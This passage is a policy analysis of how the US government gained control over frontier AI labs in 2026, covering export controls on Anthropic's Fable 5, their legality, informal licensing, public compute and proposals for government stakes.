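A seven-page document cannot contain much detail, though there may be classified annexes. In October Conner was still asking which models the framework covers and whether a lab that joins may share its models with foreign governments. Sharing matters to allies such as Britain, whose testing institute also evaluates American models before release.

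### Is answering a prompt an export?

The June 12 letter rested on an untested reading of the law. Lutnick cited two provisions in the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets the department require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

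The law firm Mayer Brown accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it found no precedent for using that concern to justify requiring a license for every foreign person in every country.

More fundamentally, using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that it is not. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code.

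Past practice supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS treated the use of software in the cloud as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

Commerce could answer that AI models differ from other cloud software because of distillation, in which someone trains a new model on many outputs from an existing one. A foreign lab can copy some of a model's abilities this way without access to its weights, and Anthropic has often complained that Chinese labs do so.

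The Harvard essay replies with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If handing over a program that someone might reverse-engineer is not a release, providing answers that someone might use for distillation should not be one either. This is a good argument about the regulations as written, but it would be less persuasive as a matter of policy if distillation became cheap and nearly complete.

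*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers Commerce a different defense. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and the control list includes some software and equipment for cyberattacks. If a model's answer tells a foreign user how to build one of these items, the answer may be controlled technology, and sending it is plainly a release. Just Security had similarly warned that a user in a restricted country might get controlled weapons designs from a public American model without stealing its weights.

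The three possible targets of a control would affect very different groups of people:

| What Commerce controls | Who loses access | How well the law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who can reach the weights | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users whose prompts would produce them | Plausibly, if the answer helps someone build or use a controlled item |
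| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because BIS has long left remote use of software alone |

Rozenshtein's theory fits the second row, but Lutnick's letter imposed the third. To justify the third, Commerce would have to show that the lab's filters are too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest. Suppose foreign users send a model a million prompts, and ten of them would produce controlled information. If a filter blocks all ten, this theory gives no reason to stop the other 999,990. If it blocks only five, Commerce can argue that a full ban is the only safe option until the lab improves the filter. The legal question therefore depends on the technical question of how good Fable 5's safeguards were, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about most.

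The Harvard essay objects that the letter names the two models rather than their answers, and does not identify any controlled items the answers would help to build. The answers also do not exist until someone asks for them, so the ban again covers only potential access. These objections seem right for the letter Lutnick sent. A narrower order about specific kinds of cyberattack information would have been easier to defend, but it would not have taken Fable 5 off the market.

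Commerce had other options. Mayer Brown suggests it could publish a control in a temporary category for new technologies, which could set one technical threshold for every developer. Treasury's sanctions already reach some cloud services. But the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington, D.C. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and said that the shutdown had caused it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company argues in its complaint that the directive went beyond what the export and sanctions laws allow. A challenger has to make an argument of this kind because Congress exempted export-control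 decisions from most of the usual judicial review of agencies.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to block. Courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, though they sometimes make an exception for short-lived orders that the government could easily repeat. No court appears to have ruled publicly on whether the directive was lawful. Commerce can therefore still rely on its reading of the law, and the next lab to receive such a letter would have no precedent to cite.

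### Licensing in practice

Several critics concluded that the United States had acquired a licensing system without passing a licensing law. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, made this argument when the president signed the order and repeated it on June 26 in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). His main complaint was that nobody knew the requirements for a license, including the administration, which seemed to have no idea what standards would make it comfortable with a broad release.

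Adam Conner, who wrote the October Lawfare article, had made the case at more length in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The executive branch now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner works for a think tank close to the Democrats, and his two articles should count as one opinion. Ball's agreement counts for more because he comes from the other side of politics.

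The administration says it does not require labs to get a license before release. It describes the review as voluntary and points out that the executive order states that it creates no permit requirement. By its account, it imposed export controls as a last resort against a company that would not fix a specific problem, and lifted them once the company fixed it. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

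But Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, also gave the critics their best evidence by presenting those controls as the penalty for declining a voluntary review. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that labs that ignore the voluntary process now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

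The arrangement lacks some of the safeguards of ordinary licensing. A company that applies for an ordinary license can read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal if it loses. The labs could do none of this in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because the government acted after the launch and without any agreed threshold for danger. The missing procedures could also become a constitutional problem. If courts decide that a model's answers are protected speech, a system of advance government approval will need clear standards, quick decisions and a way to appeal to a judge.

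Anthropic objected to the process and the technical judgment in its own case, but it still wants the government to have some power to stop a release. In an essay published days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that officials should be able to block a model that outside tests find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

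### Whether the review made the models safer

The government can point to a concrete improvement in the new classifier that Anthropic worked with officials to train during the standoff. The classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating the severity of ways around safeguards, and set up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

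It is less clear how much danger the new classifier removed. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker public models could also do. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought Fable 5 had been well protected when Commerce forced it off the market. But Anthropic is an interested party, and CAISI has not published its results. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

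The evidence from GPT-5.6 is even weaker. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its own safeguards before the launch and kept testing during the limited preview, so outsiders cannot tell which changes came from the government's requests and which OpenAI would have made anyway.

Government testing probably helps on balance. The agencies know things about foreign hackers that no lab does, and a second team of testers usually finds something the first missed. But most of that benefit comes from early access, which both labs were already providing. The worldwide shutdown added pressure to fix one problem quickly, but it also left everyone who used Fable 5 without the model for 19 days, including people using it to defend their own systems.

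### Which decisions moved to the government

The release decision moved the furthest. In June the Commerce Department kept one lab's flagship model off the market, and a request from officials was enough to delay another's. Some other decisions moved with it, mostly for a short time:

| Decision | June 2026 | After the restrictions ended |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Officials decided when Fable 5 could return and when GPT-5.6 could launch broadly | The labs decide, but officials expect early access and can send another letter |
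| Who may use a model | Officials approved customers for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 opened to the public; Anthropic still coordinated wider access to Mythos 5 with the government |
| Staff | Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the two models for two weeks | Access restored |
| Compute | No change | Anthropic promised a share for government testing and research |
| Training and profits | No direct control | No direct control |

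Refusing would have been far more damaging here than in the Pentagon dispute, where Anthropic could turn down the military's terms and keep nearly all of its revenue. If the government issued an export order, a lab's executives would risk prison by defying it, while obeying it could end all income from the lab's newest model within hours. No lab could afford to lose that income for long, so a request backed by the threat of such an order is hard to refuse, even if the order might eventually fail in court.

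The formal controls lasted 18 days, and no second order of this kind appears to have become public. The government may have lost interest in controlling releases, or labs may now share their models early and settle any objections in private, so that Commerce doesn't need to send another letter. The second explanation fits better with Kessler's testimony and Anthropic's commitments, but the White House refuses to release the seven pages that would show what labs have to do and what happens if they decline.

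## Public compute, power and government shareholdings

The government can gain influence over labs by supplying the land, electricity, chips and money they need, as well as by restricting them with blacklists and export orders. A lab that leased federal land or owed the Treasury money would have to keep to the terms of the lease or loan, without any official having to threaten it. This control is only as strong as the lab's need for the help, so the amount of help matters more than the government's legal powers.

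### Land, permits and electricity

The Department of Energy owns large, guarded sites left over from the nuclear weapons program. In July 2025 it chose four to offer to data center developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Developers pay for the buildings, while the government supplies the land and, as landlord, has a say in the lease terms.

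President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure would have required companies leasing federal sites to meet security standards and evaluate the national security implications of models they developed there. President Trump revoked it that July through Executive Order 14318, which AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* cites in arguing against public help for the industry. The new order speeds up federal permits for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and it drops Biden's conditions on models.

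Faster federal permitting helps only projects that need a federal permit. Data centers on private land depend mainly on state and local approval, so a developer who dislikes the terms of a federal lease can build there instead.

Electricity is harder to replace. Utilities, state regulators and regional grid operators decide most connections, but the federal government has been seeking a bigger role. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that the federal electricity regulator set rules for connecting users that draw more than 20 megawatts, with faster treatment for those that agree to cut their use when power is short. A lab that took this offer would give up a little control over when its chips run. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department authorized grid operators to call on data centers' backup generators.

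These measures treat all large users alike, so they are closer to ordinary regulation than to soft nationalization. A lab can also avoid some of them by generating its own power, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. The measures would give officials leverage over a particular lab if officials started choosing who connects to the grid first.

### Loans and guarantees

Federal energy loans have mostly gone to power companies. In November 2025, for example, the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a Three Mile Island reactor whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. The loan's terms bind Constellation but not Microsoft's AI business.

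OpenAI has asked the White House for more direct help. In January 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) listed the company's requests, including tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure and an expansion of a tax credit meant for semiconductors. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had also suggested a federal "backstop" for data center financing, but she took back the word the same night. The next day Sam Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, Tom's Hardware reported.

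David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, had already ruled out a bailout that morning. In a post quoted by The Blaze, he wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

Suppose a lab wants to borrow $10 billion for a data center. Private lenders ask for 9% interest, but would accept 5% if the government promised to repay them should the lab default. The guarantee saves the lab $400 million a year in interest, and the Treasury pays nothing unless the lab defaults. In return, officials could require security standards, a reserved share of the chips, or their consent before anyone sells the site. If the lab did default, the government would repay the lenders and could end up owning the data center.

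The Energy Department has already used a loan to get shares. In the fall of 2025 it renegotiated a loan of about $2.3 billion to Lithium Americas, a mining company, and received the right to 5% of the company and 5% of its main project. Lithium Americas could not easily refuse because it needed the money to build its mine.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest federal program for public compute is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The department plans to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated experiments in one platform for AI research.

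In December 2025, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed memoranda of understanding to take part. Such memoranda usually record an intention to cooperate and impose few obligations. Trump's order also told the department to set rules for outside partners on security, the vetting of users and the ownership of inventions. Those rules cover work on the government's platform and don't give officials a say over the models a lab sells to other customers.

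The program has grown quickly since. By October 2026 it had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) put the program's cost at $5 billion, with several agencies contributing. Large teams applying for one $293 million funding round had to include a company.

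But much of the computing power for the Genesis Mission, a public program meant to supply scientists with AI, comes from the companies. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 firms promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits in October. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed.

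### Whether any lab depends on public help

No frontier lab appears to depend on the government for compute. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a planned flagship machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That same month Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. That is up to ten times as many chips as planned for Solstice, though the two kinds are not equivalent.

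The gap in money is wider. In early 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend roughly $650 billion on capital projects that year, much of it on AI data centers. The $5 billion for Genesis is less than 1% of that.

| What the government supplies | What it can ask for in return | What a lab can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Land at Energy Department sites | Security rules and other lease terms | Build on private land |
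| Faster federal permits | Compliance with the permit | Choose a site that needs only state and local permits |
| Faster grid connections | Lower use when power is short | Wait, or generate its own power |
| Loans and guarantees | Security rules, reserved chips, shares | Borrow or sell shares privately, at a higher price |
| Supercomputers | Priority for public research, vetting of users | Rent chips from a cloud company |
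| Scientific data from the national laboratories | Rules on access and on inventions | Very little, for some data |

The last row could matter more in time. Some of the Energy Department laboratories' data comes from decades of experiments, including nuclear tests, that no company could repeat. If AI progress came to depend on such data, the department would have something AI labs could not buy elsewhere. At present, AI labs seem to want the data mainly for particular scientific projects.

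OpenAI could withdraw its $200 million donation to Genesis without losing any of the chips it trains on. It might lose some of the government's goodwill, which has mattered a lot to AI companies since the government began deciding when they could release models. The donations are therefore better evidence of the government's power over releases than of any power it gets from Genesis.

### What a stake, a golden share and a profit share each decide

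A government that puts money into a company can ask for part of it. The three usual forms give it very different powers.

A government with a minority stake holds ordinary shares, which let it vote on directors and mergers but not on which model to train or when to release it. A 10% stake rarely decides a vote, and never does if one group holds 51%. Any real power a minority investor has usually comes from a separate agreement, such as one that gives it a board seat.

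A golden share is a special share that lets the government veto certain company decisions, however many votes it holds. The company's charter or a contract lists those decisions. A profit share gives the government money but no votes.

The second Trump administration used all three in 2025:

| | Intel | U.S. Steel | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Minority stake of about 10% | Golden share | Share of revenue from some chip sales to China |
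| What the company got | $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already been awarded | Approval of its takeover by Nippon Steel of Japan | Permission to export |
| Votes | The government votes with Intel's board, with limited exceptions | A veto over listed decisions | None |
| Board seat | None | One independent director | None |

The Intel stake is almost entirely passive. The government gave up most of its freedom to vote its shares and accepted no special rights to information. However, it received a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel ever stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrant makes it costly for Intel to sell the business, even though the government has no vote on a sale.

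The written terms also leave out the pressure that produced the deal. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, though Tan kept his job. Intel's board may now pay attention to the president's wishes regardless of how the government has promised to vote its shares.

The U.S. Steel share pays no dividend, but it gives the government much more control. The company needs the president's written consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, change its name, send production or jobs abroad, cut the investment it promised, or close certain plants before agreed dates. Trump holds the veto personally while in office, and it then passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The threat of this veto kept the Illinois plant open in September 2025, three months after the takeover.

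Nvidia agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of its revenue from sales of one type of chip in China. In December, Trump allowed it to sell a more powerful chip there in return for 25%. Lawyers have questioned the arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The arrangement also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales it had previously blocked on security grounds.

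A profit share can come with public spending too. Under an October 2025 agreement to build at least $80 billion worth of nuclear reactors, the government can earn 20% of what the reactor company Westinghouse pays its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion.

### What these would mean at a frontier lab

Ordinary shares would give the government little say at OpenAI or Anthropic, the two big standalone labs. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's business, so a holder of 5% could not elect one. Anthropic's seven co-founders would keep 50.1% of the shareholder votes after its planned IPO, according to *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*, an article on the investor website Channelchek. A government with 10% of Anthropic would lose any vote in which the founders all voted against it.

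A golden share could give officials a permanent veto over releases. For example, a lab's charter could require the government's written consent before the lab released any model above a set level of hacking ability. If Anthropic had agreed to such a charter, the Commerce Department would not have needed its contested reading of export law to keep Fable 5 off the market in June. None of the main proposals of 2026 includes such a share.

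### The proposals of 2026

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, making the public their partner. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) noted that this came shortly after the Commerce Department agreed to exchange $2 billion in grants for shares in IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other quantum computing companies. Government stakes in technology companies had become fairly routine by then, but those companies had all received public money or a government approval in return, while OpenAI was proposing to give its shares away.

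Altman had been raising the idea with officials since early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would pay citizens a share of the gains from AI. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested donating 5% of itself, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Under the plan, other big AI companies would do the same, but none had signed up.

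Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported on July 2 that the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 about six days later. The suspicious timing is weak evidence that OpenAI offered shares in exchange for approval, since Altman began pitching a government stake more than a year before anyone held up an OpenAI model. OpenAI also had other reasons to be generous. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, argued that donating a small stake before the company went public would cost relatively little and earn a lot of goodwill.

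Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much and would make it compulsory. Under the bill he released on June 18, AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock. LPE Project, a left-leaning site on law and economics, explains that a company could pay such a tax by issuing new shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to give the public half the company.

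A commission of seven, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, the commission's job would include blocking decisions that would hurt Americans. With half the votes, it could stop any ordinary shareholder resolution but could not pass one alone. Shareholders don't vote on model releases, so board seats would matter more. Sanders called for equal representation on the boards in his newspaper article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. If the commission also had half the directors, it could block nearly any decision that comes before a board, and every large lab would come close to being a de facto government project.

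The promised payments look doubtful. Sanders expects the fund to pay out 5% of its value each year, or about $1,000 per person. If the fund is worth $7 trillion, that is $350 billion a year. The bill would forbid the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of the shares and receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Anthropic's $17 billion in third-quarter revenue did not cover its costs. Sanders has acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which also described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

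Anthropic has not backed either plan. An unnamed source told Reuters in July that the company and the administration had not discussed a stake, and Anthropic declined to comment. Amodei prefers taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports savings accounts for citizens that, unlike existing accounts of this type, could hold stakes in AI companies. The company would consider sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing only if AI caused unprecedented unemployment.

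| Proposal | Size | Votes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's donation | 5% | Not settled | No agreement announced |
| Trump's partnership | Not stated | Not stated | Trump says he might do it |
| Sanders's stock tax | 50% | Yes, used by a public commission | A bill with poor prospects |
| Anthropic's accounts | Not stated | None for the government | A policy paper |

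Trump's latest known position is from a TIME interview published on October 1. He said he would not nationalize the labs, but when asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump credited the Intel stake with making the government about $60 billion.

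Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that current law probably requires congressional authorization before the government can hold equity in private companies. Even if the president and a company agreed to a deal, they might therefore need Congress's approval, unless the shares were routed through an affiliated body. Chaudhry also said neither OpenAI's plan nor Sanders's had settled who would run the fund or how it would pay households.

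### Who should get the money, and who should get the votes

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from the collective knowledge of humanity, so the public is owed part of the proceeds. Chaudhry's argument relies less on where the training data came from. He expects AI to change labor markets faster than existing social programs can handle, and he thinks democratic government should decide who captures the value. Some of the people who stand to gain most agree that they should share. In an essay quoted in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), Amodei warned fellow billionaires that if they did not support a good version of higher taxes, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

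Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, rejects every form of public ownership. He argues that officials who own part of an industry start choosing which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and that companies then compete for political favor instead of customers. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the board, concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers.

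Thierer also worries that a government with influence over an AI company could press it to change what its models tell people, much as the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters over their coverage. This seems to be his best argument, because AI models, unlike steel, can be used to shape public opinion. But it is an argument against giving governments votes and vetoes. A fund that only collected dividends would give officials less leverage, and Thierer accepts broad taxes as a way to deal with concerns about AI.

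Grabow's complaint that presidents of both parties have stretched the Defense Production Act also applies to government shareholdings. Even if one president accepts a passive stake in a lab, a later president may not keep it passive.

Neither critic says much about how owning shares would affect the government as a regulator. Suppose the public fund held the 5% stake in OpenAI and officials were considering a delay to the company's next model. If the delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the fund would lose about $4.3 billion. Officials would then have a reason to approve a model they thought needed more testing. An order against Anthropic, however, might raise the value of the stake, and OpenAI would be close to becoming a favoured lab.

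Equal stakes in every lab would remove that bias, because the government would gain nothing when one lab took customers from another. But it would lose money whenever it imposed costs on all of them, which would bias it against doing so.

Taxes avoid most of this conflict, since the government already depends on tax from every industry it regulates. But a tax on profits raises nothing from an unprofitable company, whereas shares give the public part of any rise in value from the first day. A passive fund run with some independence from the agencies that review models would be a reasonable compromise. OpenAI's plan could develop into one, but it still lacks the details that would make the fund passive.

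### After the fall in AI shares

In July OpenAI could offer a stake on its own terms because it did not need the government's money. The Next Web contrasted this with Intel, which needed capital and had little room to negotiate. The main index of chip stocks then lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December 2026, and investors have begun to doubt that spending on data centers will pay off.

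A fall of that size makes private money more expensive but still available. At a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI could raise $42.6 billion by selling a 5% stake. If its valuation fell by a quarter, to $639 billion, it would have to sell about 6.7% to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders would be unhappy, but they would probably still prefer this to a federal loan with conditions. Google can pay for its models out of its other businesses, so it has even less reason to ask for help.

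A much deeper fall would be different, because OpenAI cannot pay for its planned compute if investors stop buying its shares and debt. It told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. Sacks's argument against a bailout also depends on labs failing one at a time. A general loss of confidence would hit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, and few rivals would be able to replace them.

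A government that already owned part of a lab would find it harder to let that lab fail, as The Decoder noted about OpenAI's offer. But a rescue would be unpopular. Warren has accused OpenAI of wanting to keep its profits and pass its losses to taxpayers, and Sanders's bill would ban bailouts from the fund. An administration that rescued a lab anyway would need to show that the public got something for its money, so it would likely demand shares, security rules or guaranteed military access in return. The administration does not appear to have announced any rescue or new loan program for the labs since the fall began.

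A sale to a richer technology company seems more likely than the public takeover that Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed, at least as a first resort. The government could still intervene in a sale, because large mergers need antitrust approval and an interagency committee can review foreign investments for national security risks. U.S. Steel received no rescue money but gave the government a golden share to win approval for a foreign takeover. A lab that turned to investors in Japan or the Gulf could face the same demand.

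## How separate measures add up to control

A lab rarely faces just one of these measures. Within one year, as other labs watched, Anthropic dealt with a Pentagon blacklist and an export order, and warned investors that the government might target its staff's visas next.

The Cairo Review describes how such measures could build on each other in four stages:

1. **Visibility.** Officials learn what the labs are doing from model tests, incident reports and disclosures about large computing clusters.
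2. **Conditional permission.** Officials gain a say over some launches, over who may use the riskiest abilities, and over whether a lab may publish its weights.
3. **Operational integration.** Labs run classified projects, come to depend on defense and intelligence contracts, and receive chips and power on government priority.
4. **Formal takeover.** The state considers this seriously only if the first three stages fail to give it what it wants, or after a crisis.

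The article also names four triggers that could push Washington to the third stage or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its developer says that general release is unsafe.
- Officials learn of a major training run or a jump in ability too late, or cannot evaluate it themselves.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models.
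- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Two of these triggers had at least partly happened by December 2026. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the general public because of its hacking abilities, and for a time Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems. The first trigger gives labs that want to stay independent some reason to keep quiet about their models' dangers, because a public warning gives officials a reason to restrict the model.

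The stages did not arrive in order. Intelligence and defense agencies were using Claude in 2024, well before officials decided when any lab could launch a model. The government also had less visibility into the labs for a while, when President Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule. The first three stages seem better understood as layers that a government can add or remove separately.

### Which rights have moved

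Visibility alone transfers none of a lab's decision rights, but the other two layers do transfer some:

| Decision right | January 2025 | December 2026 | Layer behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The labs, which had to report their largest runs until Trump revoked the rule that month | The labs, though training a model to refuse military tasks may now cost a lab its defense work | Operational integration |
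| Release | The labs; OpenAI and Anthropic let the government run tests | The labs on paper; officials can delay a launch in practice | Conditional permission |
| Military use | The labs could set limits by contract | The government, at any lab that wants new defense contracts | Operational integration |
| Other uses | The labs | The labs, except when officials limit who gets a new model | Conditional permission |
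| Staff | The labs, except on secret work | The same, though an export order can cut off foreign employees | Conditional permission |
| Compute | The labs and their cloud providers | The same, though Anthropic has promised a share for government tests | Conditional permission |
| Profits | The labs and their investors | The same | None |

The government has clearly gained control over military use. It also has strong control over model releases, but the evidence for that comes almost entirely from June 2026. The labs still make most of the other decisions, so no lab is close to being a de facto government project.

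### Why a threat can work unused

A simple model helps explain how officials gained this much control with so few formal orders. A lab complies with a request when it would lose less by complying than it expects to lose by refusing. The expected loss from refusing is the chance that officials carry out their threat, multiplied by what the lab would lose before a court could act.

Suppose a new model would earn $50 million a day, and officials ask the lab to delay its launch by 10 days. (All figures here are invented.) Complying would cost the lab $500 million. If it refuses, officials might order the model off the market. A judge would need 40 days to lift the order, which would cost the lab $2 billion. The lab should comply if it thinks the chance of such an order is above 25%.

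| Situation | Chance of an order | Loss before a court acts | Expected loss from refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials have never punished a lab | 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | Refuse |
| Officials have just punished a rival | 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion | Comply |
| The same, but a judge would act in 5 days | 50% | $250 million | $125 million | Refuse |

The only difference between the first two rows is that, in the second, the lab has learned that officials are willing to act. In the third row, a court that rules quickly protects the lab, even though officials are just as willing to punish it.

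Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic. If she is right, the government acted partly to frighten other companies. Trade associations told her court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, is certain that OpenAI "took note" of what happened to Anthropic, both before it signed its Pentagon contract and before it limited GPT-5.6. He cannot know what OpenAI's executives were thinking, but they are unlikely to have ignored it.

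Threats from different agencies also add up, even if the agencies do not coordinate. Suppose four agencies could each impose a separate $2 billion loss on a lab that refuses a request, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. The expected loss from refusing is $200 million per agency, or $800 million in total. If complying would cost the lab more than $200 million but less than $800 million, the combined threat is enough to make it comply, although no single agency's threat would be.

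Officials can also get more from a lab by splitting a large demand into small requests. If each request costs the lab $100 million and each refusal carries an expected loss of $200 million, the lab will agree every time. After ten requests it has given up $1 billion, though it would have refused a single $1 billion request backed by the same threat. A board that foresaw this might refuse the first request, but it would have to explain to investors why it had risked so much over something so small.

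In the model, complying removes the threat, but this may not be true in practice. During the lawsuit, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of its contract. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment just by accepting the Pentagon's terms. A lab has little reason to comply if the government seems determined to punish it anyway. For example, if complying only reduces the chance of an order from 50% to 30%, it saves the lab an expected $400 million but costs $500 million.

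Some boards also care about more than money. Anthropic told the court that dropping its two limits on military use "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It therefore had far more to lose by complying than the contract was worth, which helps explain why it refused terms that its rivals accepted.

### Why a later win in court may not help

Just Security predicted in June that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system with no plausible basis in statute. That may be right about the law, but judges can't block an order until one has been issued and they have had time to review it. Commerce lifted its June order before any court had ruled on it. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so it had no order to challenge.

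The Pentagon case moved slowly too. In early March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, by early September. Lin's final ruling came days before that deadline, and the D.C. Circuit's came more than three weeks after it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit also held that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless, because the company had since argued its case to the department and lost. At least when it can claim urgency, the department can apparently exclude a supplier first and hear the supplier's objections later. The appeals in the two cases could last for years.

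Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's say over how the military uses its models. Anthropic had that say because the Pentagon agreed to it in a contract, and striking down the blacklist would not require the Pentagon to sign such a contract again. The department now has other suppliers who accept its terms.

Customers may also not come back. In the invented example, if one customer in ten leaves during the 40-day shutdown and stays away for a year after it ends, that costs the lab about another $1.8 billion, nearly as much as the shutdown itself. The lab would recover none of that money even if a court ruled in its favor.

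### What makes control last

Working with AI labs gives the government reasons to want more control over them. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. An agency that plans its operations around a model will want a guarantee that the supplier cannot withdraw it. The labs depend much less on the government's money than the agency does on their models, at least for now.

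As long as the review framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat labs alike. Stan reports that officials previewed it to the big companies but largely left out open-source developers. Knowing the rules gives the big companies an advantage, so they have the least reason to demand publication, even though they are best placed to do so.

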